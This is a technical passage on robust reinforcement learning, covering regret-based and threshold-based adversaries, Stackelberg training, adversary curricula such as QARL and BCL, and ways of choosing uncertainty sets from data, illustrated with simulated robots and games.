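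PAIRED's estimate of regret can be wrong when returns vary by chance. To reduce noise, PAIRED subtracts the protagonist's average return from the return of the antagonist's best episode, so even identical agents show some regret on average. With four episodes each and a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate averages about 10 points. An adversary could therefore increase its reward by choosing environments that are merely unpredictable.

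### Why low regret doesn't guarantee a high worst-case return

Lanier and colleagues object that regret selects the tasks where better behavior would make the most difference, rather than the hardest feasible ones. This can change the result, as with Hopper's fast and careful gaits. With $\kappa = 56$, pushes of up to 7 newtons are feasible.

| Push | Return of fast gait | Return of careful gait | Regret of fast gait | Regret of careful gait |
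|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 newtons | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| 7 newtons | 30 | 56 | 26 | 0 |

If the robot has to commit to one gait, minimax regret picks the fast one, whose largest regret is 26, compared with 30 for the careful one. FARR picks the careful gait, whose worst return is 56, compared with 30 for the fast one. Under the regret criterion, losing 30 points on calm ground is worse than losing 26 under a strong push, even though the robot earns much less in the second case. Which criterion is better depends on what the designer wants. Lanier and colleagues describe regret as useful for training a broadly capable agent when there is no preference over tasks.

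An unsolvable task has zero regret only if all policies do equally badly on it. In Lava World, when the goal is in the lava, a protagonist that searches for it loses 20 points when it could have lost only 15, so its regret is 5. The adversary trained on regret placed most goals on the platform but some in the lava, and the protagonist's worst-case return on the feasible goals was not the best possible.

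Another weakness of minimax regret is that it limits only the largest regret. If one maze unavoidably has a regret of 30, a policy may also have a regret of 30 on mazes where 0 was possible. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) improves the policy on environments that earlier adversaries didn't choose, while keeping its regret on those they did. The paper proves that each round lowers the worst-case regret on the remaining environments or leaves it unchanged. This result doesn't guarantee anything about the worst-case return.

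### An adversary that values solvable tasks

Peide Huang, Mengdi Xu and colleagues combine the zero-sum and regret objectives in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*. Their adversary maximizes

$$\beta\,\big(-J(\pi,\nu)\big) + (1-\beta)\,\max_{\pi'} J(\pi',\nu)$$

An additional "oracle" agent, trained in the current environment, estimates the second term. With $\beta = 1$ the adversary is the ordinary zero-sum adversary, with $\beta = 0.5$ it maximizes regret, and with $\beta = 0$ it makes the environment as easy as possible.

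The adversary's incentive reverses at β = 0.5. If the protagonist earns the best achievable return, $V$, the adversary's objective is $(1-2\beta)V$. When β is above 0.5, the adversary gains by lowering $V$, making the task harder for every policy. When β is below 0.5, it gains by making the task easier. At exactly 0.5, changing $V$ does not affect its objective.

Huang and colleagues' results fit this calculation. They trained a simulated spacecraft to land while the adversary delayed its commands by up to 10 steps. Protagonists trained with β at 0.4 or 0.5 stayed robust to different delays. At 0.6 and 1 they were too conservative, and at 0 they were not robust. Adjusting β automatically worked about as well as fixing it at 0.4 or 0.5.

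Another experiment used a highway task, in which the protagonist has to merge into traffic while the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. The zero-sum adversary, with three updates for each protagonist update, learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane before the protagonist could enter. The protagonist then learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. With $\beta = 0.5$, the protagonist learned to enter the middle lane and move straight on to the left lane, and it did better over the full range of aggressiveness.

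The name of the method comes from its account of who moves first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. Huang and colleagues make the protagonist the leader, because a deployed policy is fixed before the environment tests it. With $x$ for the protagonist's parameters and $y^*(x)$ for the adversary's best reply, the protagonist follows the gradient

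$$\frac{d}{dx} J\big(x, y^*(x)\big) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x} + \frac{dy^*}{dx}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial y}$$

RARL uses only the first term. The second term accounts for how the adversary will respond to the update, and computing it requires a matrix of second derivatives whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. A Hopper policy with two layers of 64 units has about 5,000 parameters, so the matrix has about 26 million entries. With 256 units per layer, it would have nearly 5 billion.

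The highway comparison changes both the adversary's objective and the learning rule, so it can't show which change helped. On the landing task, Huang and colleagues kept $\beta = 0.5$ and changed only the learning rule. The Stackelberg gradient gave more stable training and less variable performance than alternating updates.

### A different regret for false sensor readings

*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) uses "regret" to mean the adversary's effective strength, rather than a comparison between the policy and a better one. Under this definition, a robot that earns nothing with or without the adversary has zero regret.

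Computing the worst case over all adversaries is expensive, so they replace it with a sum over steps. At each step, the robot takes an action based on a reading $z$, and the true state may be any $s$ within the error limit. The step contributes the largest possible drop in reward:

$$R(z,a) - \min_{s \in N(z)} R(s,a)$$

where $N(z)$ is the set of states that the reading could stand for. Minimizing the total steers the robot away from situations where a small sensor error matters a lot. A car, for example, leaves more room around other vehicles. Belaire and colleagues admit that the objective can be too conservative when few states are risky. For one version, they therefore train another network to choose in each state between the action with the highest value and the action with the lowest regret.

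The table compares a version built on PPO with two other methods, WocaR and RADIAL. RADIAL penalizes policies whose actions change with small errors. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the return under attack. The highway attack is a learned adversary, and the robot attack searches for the reading that most changes the policy's action.

| Task | RADIAL | WocaR | Regret defense with PPO |
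|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 28.6 / 2.4 | 21.5 / 6.2 | 21.0 / 20.6 |
| Hopper | 3,737 / 2,401 | 3,136 / 1,510 | 3,473 / 2,783 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,724 / 4,008 | 3,993 / 3,530 | 4,426 / 4,240 |
| Walker2d | 5,251 / 3,895 | 4,594 / 3,928 | 4,743 / 3,922 |

The regret defense is far ahead under attack on the highway task, but not on Walker2d. The robot results are also weak evidence of worst-case robustness, because they don't include a learned adversary. In the large 2026 test by Andam and colleagues, learned adversaries reduced WocaR's return on HalfCheetah below zero.

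### Reward-preserving attacks

A threshold like FARR's applies to whole tasks, so it can't tell the adversary to be gentle on a bridge and rough on open ground. In their 2026 paper, Schott and colleagues set the limit separately for each state and action. Let $Q_{\text{nom}}$ be the best achievable return from there without a disturbance, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable return against the strongest adversary in the uncertainty set. An attack is α-reward-preserving if the best policy against it can still earn at least

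$$Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{nom}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

With a nominal value of 100, a worst case of 20 and a kept fraction α of 0.3, at least 44 must stay reachable.

The narrow bridge, with the same rewards as before, shows how this rule affects the adversary's strength. Suppose the strongest adversary can make the robot fall for certain, so the worst-case reward for crossing is −10. If the adversary uses the same slip probability on every step, the rule requires the robot's chance of crossing safely to be at least α. The safe detour still gives a reward of 4, and staying put gives 0.

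| Kept fraction α | Highest slip probability per step | Value of crossing | Best choice with a detour | Best choice without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11% | −4 | detour | stay put |
| 0.6 | 5% | 2 | detour | cross |
| 0.8 | 2% | 6 | cross | cross |

At α = 0.6, the robot crosses the bridge only when there is no other way. On the open ground, where slipping has no penalty, the rule lets the adversary use its full budget. At α = 0.3, however, the robot doesn't cross even when the bridge is the only way, so keeping a fraction of the return doesn't guarantee that the task is still worth attempting.

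Schott and colleagues derive a general rule for when the robot changes its mind. Suppose one action is better by $d_{\text{nom}}$ without a disturbance, and a safer action is better by $d_{\text{worst}}$ in the worst case. Apart from a correction that shrinks with the uncertainty set, the robot switches to the safer action when

$$d_{\text{worst}} > \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, d_{\text{nom}}$$

The ratio is 0.43 at α = 0.3 and 1.5 at α = 0.6. An action that gives up 10 nominal points therefore has to gain at least 4.3 points in the worst case at α = 0.3, and at least 15 at α = 0.6.

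Under this rule, if the uncertainty set is so large that the worst case is equally bad for every action, $d_{\text{worst}}$ is always zero and the robot never switches. Schott and colleagues prove that the nominal policy is then still optimal. The robot may learn to recover from disturbances, but it won't learn to avoid risky routes. The designer still has to choose the uncertainty set, and making it larger can make the robot less cautious.

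In the small grid world where ordinary robust value iteration avoided the path to the reward, the same algorithm with α = 0.3 reached the reward. The algorithm first computes the nominal and worst-case values, then slowly adjusts the attack strength for each state and action until the limit holds. It is only guaranteed to find a locally stable solution.

### Learning how strong each attack may be

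With neural networks, nobody can compute the best achievable return at every state. Schott and colleagues replace the best policy with a slowly updated copy of the protagonist. One network, called the critic, estimates the return that this copy would earn if the adversary attacked now with magnitude η. Another estimates the copy's return without attacks and under constant attacks at the maximum magnitude, which gives the limit. At each step, the method does the following:

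1. Estimate the return for 40 candidate magnitudes, each 0.75 times the one before.
2. Pick the largest magnitude whose estimate stays above the limit.
3. Draw the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution that exceeds this value only 1% of the time.

The last step gives the critic data on all magnitudes, but it also makes most attacks much weaker than the limit allows. The average draw is about 22% of the largest permitted magnitude. Using a copy of the protagonist also means that the limit now reflects what the current policy can handle, which may be much less than what is solvable.

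Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah with false sensor readings. They trained a policy for 20 million steps without attacks, then 30 million with them, using three random seeds per setting. The error limit was 0.3 for the attacks that define the worst case, with occasional draws up to 0.5. Policies trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 remained robust at all test magnitudes, and 0.6 was best. That policy got more reward than policies trained on constant or uniformly random magnitudes, both without attacks and under the main attack.

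In tests with two other attacks, policies trained for a specific magnitude sometimes did slightly better at that magnitude, but worse without attacks or under stronger ones. All three attacks use gradient calculations or random noise, so a learned adversary might find more weaknesses. Schott and colleagues describe a version for attacks on the dynamics but leave testing it to future work, so the bridge example has not yet been tested with deep learning.

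### Disturbances that are unsolvable but happen

The main objection to all these methods is that disturbances that no policy can handle may still occur in deployment. The cabinet may really be locked, and a robot trained with FARR would reach for the bowl anyway because it never encountered a locked cabinet in training. With the invented payoffs, reaching is still the better choice if the cabinet is locked less than half the time and the bowl is otherwise in the middle. If a failed attempt broke the arm and lost 50 points, reaching would be worthwhile only if the cabinet was locked less than 2% of the time.

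Lanier and colleagues state that it is safe to ignore infeasible disturbances if the designer knows that an optimal policy could earn at least $\kappa$ in every environment the robot will meet, or if the designer doesn't care how the robot behaves below that return. In the second case, a warehouse robot's route to an unreachable shelf may not matter, but it does if one route ends in a collision.

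Two policies can both score below the threshold and still differ a lot. With $\kappa = 65$, the largest feasible push on Hopper is 3.5 newtons, and the robot learns the fast gait. Under a push of 20 newtons, the careful gait scores 130 points higher than the fast one, but FARR does not count this advantage because neither gait reaches 65.

Choosing the threshold $\kappa$ also sets the adversary's strength. For Hopper's two gaits, it is equivalent to choosing a maximum force, since a threshold of 60 allows pushes of up to 5 newtons, 50 allows 10, and 30 allows 20. In the bowl game, doing nothing earns 0, so lowering $\kappa$ from 1 to 0 makes the locked cabinet feasible, and the robot goes back to doing nothing. Lanier and colleagues accept that tuning the adversary's limits by hand may be reasonable when there are few of them. Their argument for a threshold is strongest when the adversary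 controls many things at once, such as layouts, object positions and forces, since one number then replaces many limits. It also helps if success and failure are clearly separate, as in Lava World, where any threshold between the return for the hardest platform goal and −15 gives the same feasible set.

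## Raising the adversary's power during training

A full-strength adversary can make a task too hard for an untrained policy, even when the task is solvable. The robot that must take ten steps without falling to earn a reward succeeds about once in 330 tries if the adversary acts from the start. A curriculum begins with a weak adversary and strengthens it as the protagonist learns.

### The argument for a curriculum

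The argument has three premises:

1. The game against the full-strength adversary is worth solving.
2. Training on that game from the start usually fails.
3. Solving a weaker game first brings the protagonist close to a solution of the stronger one.

The first premise depends on the final budget. If deployment never contains disturbances that large, a perfect curriculum still ends in a conservative policy.

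The second has the most evidence. In Li and colleagues' two-state example, about a third of starting policies ended in a trap. Zhai and colleagues add that an adversary that is too strong biases the data the protagonist learns from and can even lower its final robustness. Song and Schneider (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum*, note that adversarial methods often need an expert to keep the adversary from becoming too hard for the agent during training.

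The ten-step robot also illustrates the third premise. Suppose it first trains without the adversary until it survives 99% of undisturbed steps, but it still falls whenever the adversary disturbs it.

| Stage | Steps disturbed | Chance of surviving a disturbed step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training alone, at full strength | 30% | 0 | 2.6% |
| After training alone, at low strength | 5% | 0 | 54% |
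| After practice at low strength, at full strength | 30% | 0.9 | 69% |

At low disturbance strength, the robot encounters a disturbance in about half its attempts and still finishes often enough to learn from its successes. Once it can survive 90% of disturbances, full strength no longer prevents it from learning.

Raising the adversary's power gradually resembles homotopy continuation, a method for solving hard equations. Mathematicians solve an easy equation and follow its solution while slowly changing the equation into the hard one. This works if the solution moves smoothly, but in robust control it may jump. For example, Hopper's best gait switches from fast to careful when the push reaches 3.75 newtons. A protagonist that has perfected the fast gait by then has to learn the careful one, which it may not reach through small changes to the fast gait.

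### Schedules that follow a clock

The simplest curriculum raises the force limit at a fixed rate. Junru Sheng and colleagues proposed such a method, Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT), in 2022. Aryaman Reddi, Maximilian Tölle and colleagues tested a version of it in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*. With $i$ for the training iteration, out of 200, the limit was

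$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon_{\max}\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{i-40}{120}\Big)\Big)$$

The adversary does nothing for the first 40 iterations, has half its force at iteration 100, and reaches full force at iteration 160. At each step it searches by gradient descent for a harmful change to the protagonist's motor commands, rather than using a trained network.

A schedule that raises the adversary's force by iteration count doesn't account for what the protagonist has learned. If an unlucky run hasn't learned to stand by iteration 70, the adversary still gets a quarter of its full force.

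A gated schedule raises the adversary's power only while the protagonist's return stays above a threshold. Reddi and colleagues use this rule in two methods. Their baseline, Force Curriculum, raises the adversary's force limit. Their main method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), keeps that limit fixed and makes the adversary more skillful.

### A game in which the adversary makes mistakes

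QARL controls skill by paying the adversary for acting randomly. Entropy, written $\mathcal{H}$, measures how random a policy's choices are. It is zero when the policy always makes the same choice in a given state and largest when all choices are equally likely. The game becomes

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; J(\pi,\nu) + \tau_\pi\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) - \tau\,\mathcal{H}(\nu)$$

The coefficients $\tau_\pi$ and $\tau$ are the temperatures of the protagonist and the adversary. The adversary minimizes this expression, so it gains from a lower return and from more randomness. If $Q(s,f)$ is the protagonist's return after a push $f$ in state $s$, the adversary's best policy is

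$$\nu^*(f \mid s) \;\propto\; e^{-Q(s,f)/\tau}$$

For example, suppose that the adversary has three possible pushes, which leave the protagonist with a return of 10, 8 or 2.

| Temperature τ | Chance of each push (return 10, 8, 2) | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32%, 33%, 35% | 6.5 |
| 5 | 13%, 20%, 67% | 4.3 |
| 1 | about 0%, about 0%, nearly 100% | 2.0 |

The adversary chooses from the same three pushes in every row. It picks almost at random when its temperature is high and nearly always picks the worst push for the agent when its temperature is low.

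The entropy bonus is a KL penalty in another form. With $n$ possible pushes,

$$-\mathcal{H}(\nu) = \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \text{uniform}) - \ln n$$

so the adversary pays τ for each unit of divergence from choosing at random. The temperature is therefore a price, and a low price again means a strong adversary. But an infinite price on changing the dynamics removes the disturbance, whereas an infinite temperature leaves random pushes of up to full force.

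A quantal response equilibrium is a pair of policies in which each is the best entropy-regularized reply to the other. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995 for games whose players sometimes choose worse actions. As both temperatures go to zero, the players stop making mistakes and the equilibrium becomes a Nash equilibrium.

Higher temperatures make the game easier to train on because each player's reply changes gradually. Suppose the protagonist's return is 5.0 under one push and 5.1 under another. A perfectly skilled adversary always chooses the first, so it switches to the second if an update to the protagonist swaps the two returns. At τ = 1, the same update only lowers the adversary's chance of choosing the first push from 52.5% to 47.5%.

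Entropy also stabilizes the game with two winds, where nothing in an ordinary adversary's objective keeps the winds balanced. With an entropy bonus, the adversary's best response to an upright robot is to blow from each side half the time. The robot then stays upright about 99% of the time at a protagonist temperature of 0.2.

### From a random adversary to a skilled one

Reddi and colleagues train both agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), whose entropy bonus already has a temperature. The protagonist's temperature adjusts by SAC's usual rule. For the adversary, they keep a probability distribution $p$ over temperatures and move it toward a target distribution $p_{\text{target}}$ concentrated near zero. Each iteration works as follows:

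1. Draw several temperatures from $p$.
2. For each one, run episodes and update the adversary, with the protagonist fixed.
3. For each one, run new episodes and update the protagonist, with the adversary fixed.
4. Estimate the protagonist's return at these temperatures and choose a new distribution.

The new distribution solves

$$\min_{p}\; \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{target}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p}[J(\tau)] \ge \xi, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) \le 0.5$$

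where $J(\tau)$ is the return against the adversary at temperature τ. The first constraint is the gate. The adversary may improve only as long as the expected return stays at or above ξ. The second limits how far the distribution moves in one update.

The distribution is gamma, which covers only positive numbers. Its mean falls from 0.05 to 0.001. With a step limit of 0.5, this takes at least about a dozen updates. Each update needs 30 test episodes and each iteration supplies 10, so the fastest possible curriculum takes roughly 40 of the 200 iterations. In tests on a cart that has to swing a pole upright, a much smaller limit left the adversary unskilled at the end of training, and a much larger one made the adversary's behavior change faster than the protagonist could adapt.

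The theory starts from a completely random adversary, but a temperature of 0.05 is too low to produce one. The tasks give a reward of at most 1 point per step. By the formula for $\nu^*$, an adversary at 0.05 is about 22,000 times as likely to choose a push that loses the protagonist half a point as a harmless one. The early adversary is probably weak mainly because its network has barely trained.

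Both agents' networks also receive τ as an input, so one adversary network covers the whole range of skill. This also gives the protagonist its opponent's skill level, which is unavailable in deployment, so the designer has to fix τ, presumably near zero.

### Results on fifteen tasks

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with four other adversarial methods on 15 simulated control tasks, using 10 random seeds. One of these methods, MixedNE-LD, is a form of RARL that adds noise to the gradients to escape poor solutions. The table gives percentage differences from SAC trained without an adversary. They measured "performance" as the return in the frozen-protagonist test and tested "robustness" by changing properties such as mass and friction, with no adversary.

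| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Every adversarial method except QARL did worse against a new adversary than SAC, which was trained without one. The force limits were deliberately high, and Reddi and colleagues say the strong disturbances hindered learning. CAT and Force Curriculum both started with a weak adversary, but in these tests that was not enough to prevent the damage.

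The performance column averages each task's percentage difference, so a few tasks with low scores have a large effect. In one of them, a cart must swing up a pole and earns a reward only when the pole is near the top. SAC earned 188 there against the new adversary, QARL 203, Force Curriculum 67, RARL 47 and CAT 2. This task accounts for about 5 of the 5.7 points that RARL loses. Recalculating the column from the task averages gives QARL a gain of 7.6% instead of the published 4.2%. In the robustness column, one of the largest contributions to QARL's gain comes from a two-link arm task, where QARL earned 58 and SAC 27 out of a possible 500. Both scores are poor, but the difference counts as +115%.

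In a separate test, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal while the adversary blew wind at it. RARL settled on a poor policy. QARL's robot learned to anchor one leg and move with the other three, and it withstood winds four times as strong as in training. Force Curriculum was the only other method that succeeded at that strength, and it did so only sometimes.

### Why raising skill worked better than raising force

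Force Curriculum uses the same kind of gate as QARL, so the gate alone can't explain the difference. One plausible cause is the protagonist's early training. While Force Curriculum's force limit is near zero, the protagonist trains almost undisturbed, and the adversary learns little because its pushes have almost no effect. In QARL, the adversary can use its full force from the start, so the protagonist practices against large pushes early, and only their direction and timing become more harmful later.

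Hopper's gaits show how this could avoid the jump between solutions. If the final budget is 8 newtons, an adversary that picks its force at random between 0 and 8 pushes with 4 newtons on average, so the fast gait earns 60 and the careful one 62. The careful gait is best from the beginning and remains best at full skill. Under a rising force limit, the fast gait is best until the limit reaches 3.75 newtons, and the protagonist then has to switch to the careful one. With a final budget of 5 newtons, random pushes average only 2.5, so the fast gait is best at the start of both curricula and the advantage disappears.

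Another possible cause is that Force Curriculum's protagonist receives the current force limit as an input. On a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup, it earned 476 against the new adversary and 63 without one, and on a swing-up task it earned 367 and 163. Caution alone wouldn't explain why the policy did so much better under attack. If the protagonist received a limit of zero in the undisturbed test, it had last seen that input early in training, before it could do the task. This would also lower the robustness score, which comes from tests without an adversary. It's unclear which value it received, so the −3.3% may be weak evidence about force curricula in general.

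CAT's results also can't show whether a fixed schedule is worse than a gated one, because its adversary changes motor commands instead of pushing the body. A comparison within QARL is cleaner. On altered robots, QARL scored 28 on Hopper and 260 on Cheetah with its gated temperature schedule, against 19 and 233 with a temperature that fell at a constant rate. But QARL scored 43 on the same Hopper test in the main comparison, so two sets of runs of the same method differed by 15 points, more than the 9 points between the schedules.

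### Changing the mixing weight

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) uses the noisy action-robust MDP, in which the robot executes a blend of the policy's and the adversary's commands. Its method, A2P-SAC, adjusts the mixing weight α during training, while the baseline NR-SAC keeps it fixed. The experiments compare both with plain SAC on simulated robots with altered mass and friction, but do not test them against new adversaries.

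Raising a mixing weight makes the task harder by giving the adversary more influence and the protagonist less motor power. As the weight rises, the protagonist is in effect learning to control a robot whose motors keep weakening.

### Repeating and skipping stages

One bad stage can ruin a curriculum, because each stage starts from the policy the last one produced. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, address this for video games in which the adversary alters the pixels on the screen. They express the size of the change in steps of 1/255 of the full brightness range. Their method, BCL, raises the limit through a list of stages as follows:

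1. Start from a policy that already withstands small changes, such as 3/255.
2. Train it several times at the next limit, each time from the best policy so far.
3. Score each result by its nominal return plus its average return under attack at the current and previous limits, and keep the best.
4. Test the kept policy at higher limits and, if it already withstands some of them, skip ahead.

Repeating the training runs at each stage matters because the risk of failure compounds across stages. If a curriculum has 22 stages and each run succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of getting through all 22 is 0.7% with one run per stage and 84% with three.

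The table shows median results from three full runs of each method. In Pong, 21 is a perfect score and −21 means losing every point.

| Method | Pong, 20/255 | Freeway, 15/255 | BankHeist, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed limit | −20.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Rising limit, one run per stage | −21.0 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| BCL without skipping | 21.0 | 21.6 | 988.5 |
| BCL with skipping | 20.9 | 25.9 | 664.0 |

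The simple curriculum of rising limits mostly failed, even though Wu and Vorobeychik reported its best result from any stage. Repetition may not explain the whole difference, because BCL started with a robustly trained policy and the simple curriculum started with an ordinary one. More computation doesn't explain the difference, since BCL with skipping used about 19 training runs in Pong, fewer than the simple curriculum's 25 stages. Without skipping, BCL used 66.

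Skipping saved time and often improved the results. Wu and Vorobeychik suggest that it keeps the policy from overfitting to small disturbances. All the attacks in training and testing used gradients, so a learned adversary might still find weaknesses.

### When the final strength is infeasible

No schedule can make a task solvable if the adversary's final strength is too great for any policy. Schott and colleagues point out that some attacks defeat even an optimal policy adapted to them. If the final strength allows such attacks, a fixed schedule eventually destroys what the protagonist has learned. A gated schedule protects the policy by no longer raising the adversary's power, but the adversary then never reaches the intended strength.

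The gate stops the adversary's force from increasing whether the disturbance is infeasible or the protagonist just hasn't learned to handle it yet. Suppose Hopper's threshold is 50. A protagonist that has learned the careful gait can advance to 10 newtons. One stuck in the fast gait stops at 5 newtons, although a good policy exists for much stronger pushes.

QARL also requires the designer to find a feasible maximum force, although its curriculum makes a given maximum easier to learn against. Reddi and colleagues set a maximum for each robot, from 0.0005 on the two-link arm to 600 on the four-legged robot in the wind, and lowered it on sensitive tasks because stronger forces made the protagonist's policy collapse.

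### Choosing the gate

The threshold ξ is a new setting that depends on the scale of the rewards, and in QARL it ranges from 1 to 2,000. If ξ is too high, the adversary stays weak throughout training, and if it is too low, the threshold has no effect. For the simulated walker, ξ was 10, while trained protagonists earned between about 330 and 470 against new adversaries. The threshold therefore held the adversary back only when the protagonist failed almost completely, and after early training the limit on each update probably determined how fast the adversary's power grew.

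A suitable threshold may also change during training. Wu and Vorobeychik used the same threshold at every disturbance limit. Since even a good policy earns less under larger disturbances, their method rarely skipped stages late in training. They suggest lowering the threshold as the limit rises.

A rule that raises the adversary's power when the protagonist earns a high return can also be triggered because the adversary is weak. A high return against a weak adversary is little evidence of worst-case performance. In FruitBot, another video game, policies sometimes earned nearly full reward under the quick attack that Wu and Vorobeychik used for training but failed under a more thorough one. They stopped training when this happened because continuing made the policies less robust. The rule is more reliable if the designer tests the protagonist with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

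### Forgetting the early stages

A protagonist that finishes training against the strongest adversary may forget how to handle weak disturbances or none, as happened in the arms race on wind turbines.

QARL has some protection that its description doesn't emphasize. Its protagonist trains with SAC, which learns from a replay buffer of past experience. The buffer holds a million steps, and the protagonist collects only 500,000 (200 iterations of five 500-step episodes), so it can still learn from its first episodes at the end of training. An algorithm such as PPO, which discards old data after each update, would lack this protection.

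In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) present CurAd, a method meant to keep the critic from forgetting what it has learned as the adversary grows stronger. They trained a simulated drone to reach a destination among moving obstacles while an adversary falsified its readings more strongly at each stage. The critic's error is the gap between the return it predicts from one state and the reward plus the return it predicts from the next. CurAd keeps the distribution of these errors close to the previous stage's, as measured by a Wasserstein distance.

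They tested the drone against false satellite-positioning signals, which it had not met in training. Under a fixed false signal, it completed 99% to 100% of its missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best robust baseline. An ordinary policy without robust training came between the two, so the earlier robust methods did worse here than ordinary training. The tests compared whole methods, so they don't show how much matching the errors contributed.

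Panda and colleagues also prove that the loss of performance under a new attack is bounded if the critic's errors stay close to those from the final stage. The designer can check this condition for attacks that can be simulated, but can check it for an unknown attack only after the drone has flown under that attack.

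## Choosing the strength and checking the choice

A curriculum controls how fast the adversary's strength grows, but researchers still have to choose the maximum strength. They often do this by trial and error, lowering the cap until training no longer collapses. The resulting cap lets the protagonist learn, but it may bear little relation to the disturbances the protagonist will face.

### A radius from recorded transitions

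Suppose a robot has taken the same step 100 times on a real floor and slipped 10 times. Its true slip probability is probably near 10%, but 7% or 14% would also fit the record. A confidence region contains all the values that fit well enough, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, use regions like this as uncertainty sets. A shorter version of their work, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, shows that the region is a KL limit around the observed frequencies $\hat P$:

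$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P \,\|\, P) \le \delta$$

They suggest setting $\delta$ by resampling the data or by a large-sample approximation. For a transition with two outcomes and 95% confidence, the approximation gives $\delta = 3.84/(2n)$ after $n$ observations. A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 3.84 with 5% probability.

| Observations | KL radius | Slip probabilities in the region, if 10% of steps slipped |
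|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.019 | 5.1% to 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 8.2% to 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.00019 | 9.4% to 10.6% |

This divergence puts the observed distribution first, whereas the earlier KL radius put the nominal distribution second. The reversed order lets the adversary use events that don't appear in the data. After 100 steps without a slip, the region still includes slip probabilities up to 1.9%. This limit is too low because the approximation is poor for rare events. A floor with a 3% slip probability would produce no slips in 100 steps about 5% of the time.

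The 95% confidence level applies to one state and action. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 such regions, and about 500 of them would miss the true probabilities. To cover all of them at once with 95% confidence, the designer needs a radius of about 0.10 with 100 observations of each state and action. That radius allows slip probabilities up to 29% in the example and can make the policy very conservative.

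But the designer usually wants a guarantee on the return, which doesn't require every region to be correct. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) aims to maximize the return that a policy reaches with a given confidence. Doing this exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and the paper approximates it with robust MDPs. It reports that building the uncertainty sets from new error bounds gives significantly better guarantees than earlier work. A 2010 paper, also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses a recorded history to build one region for all the unknown parameters, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

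Nilim and El Ghaoui derive their region by assuming that the transition probabilities never change, but then let the adversary change them at every step because the game with fixed probabilities seems hard to solve. They prove that letting the probabilities change doesn't affect the value in discounted problems that never end, as long as the protagonist acts on the current state alone. That condition matters for the robot arm with the unknown load, because a constant load helps the arm only if its policy uses a record of how the load moved.

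All of this requires counting transitions, but a Hopper agent almost never visits the same state twice. A designer would instead have to measure a few physical parameters, such as friction, and use their confidence intervals as the adversary's range.

### Disturbances that are hard to detect

Because economists can't rerun the economy to collect more data, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, ask how easily a statistician could tell the adversary's worst-case model from the nominal one using existing data. It makes sense to guard against a disturbance if a good test would often pick the wrong model, since the data then can't rule the disturbance out. If the test would almost always pick the right model, the disturbance would already have shown up in the data.

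The test computes how likely the record is under each model and picks the likelier one. The detection-error probability is the average of its two error rates, one for records from each model. It is 50% when the models are identical. Suppose the nominal noise is normal and the adversary shifts its mean by $w$ standard deviations at every step. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture, gives the formula for this case:

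$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|w|\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations gives an error of 16% after 100 observations, 8% after 200 and 2% after 400.

A designer can use this to set the price λ:

1. Choose a sample size and a target error rate.
2. Solve the penalized problem with a trial λ and find the adversary's worst-case model.
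3. Simulate many records from both models and count how often the test picks the wrong one.
4. If the error rate is above the target, lower λ. If it is below, raise λ.

In a simple case, λ can be calculated without simulation. If each standard deviation of noise lowers the value by 2 points, the adversary shifts the mean of the noise by $2/\lambda$ standard deviations. An error rate of 16% then gives λ = 10 with 100 observations and λ = 20 with 400.

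The choice of error rate is a convention. Anderson and colleagues tabulate detection errors for 200 quarterly observations and report 10% at a shift of 0.18, 8% at 0.20 and 0.2% at 0.40. They describe shifts somewhat below 0.2 as difficult to detect and a shift of 0.4 as easy, so they draw the line at roughly 10%. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, likewise recommend using detection errors to keep the amount of robustness empirically plausible.

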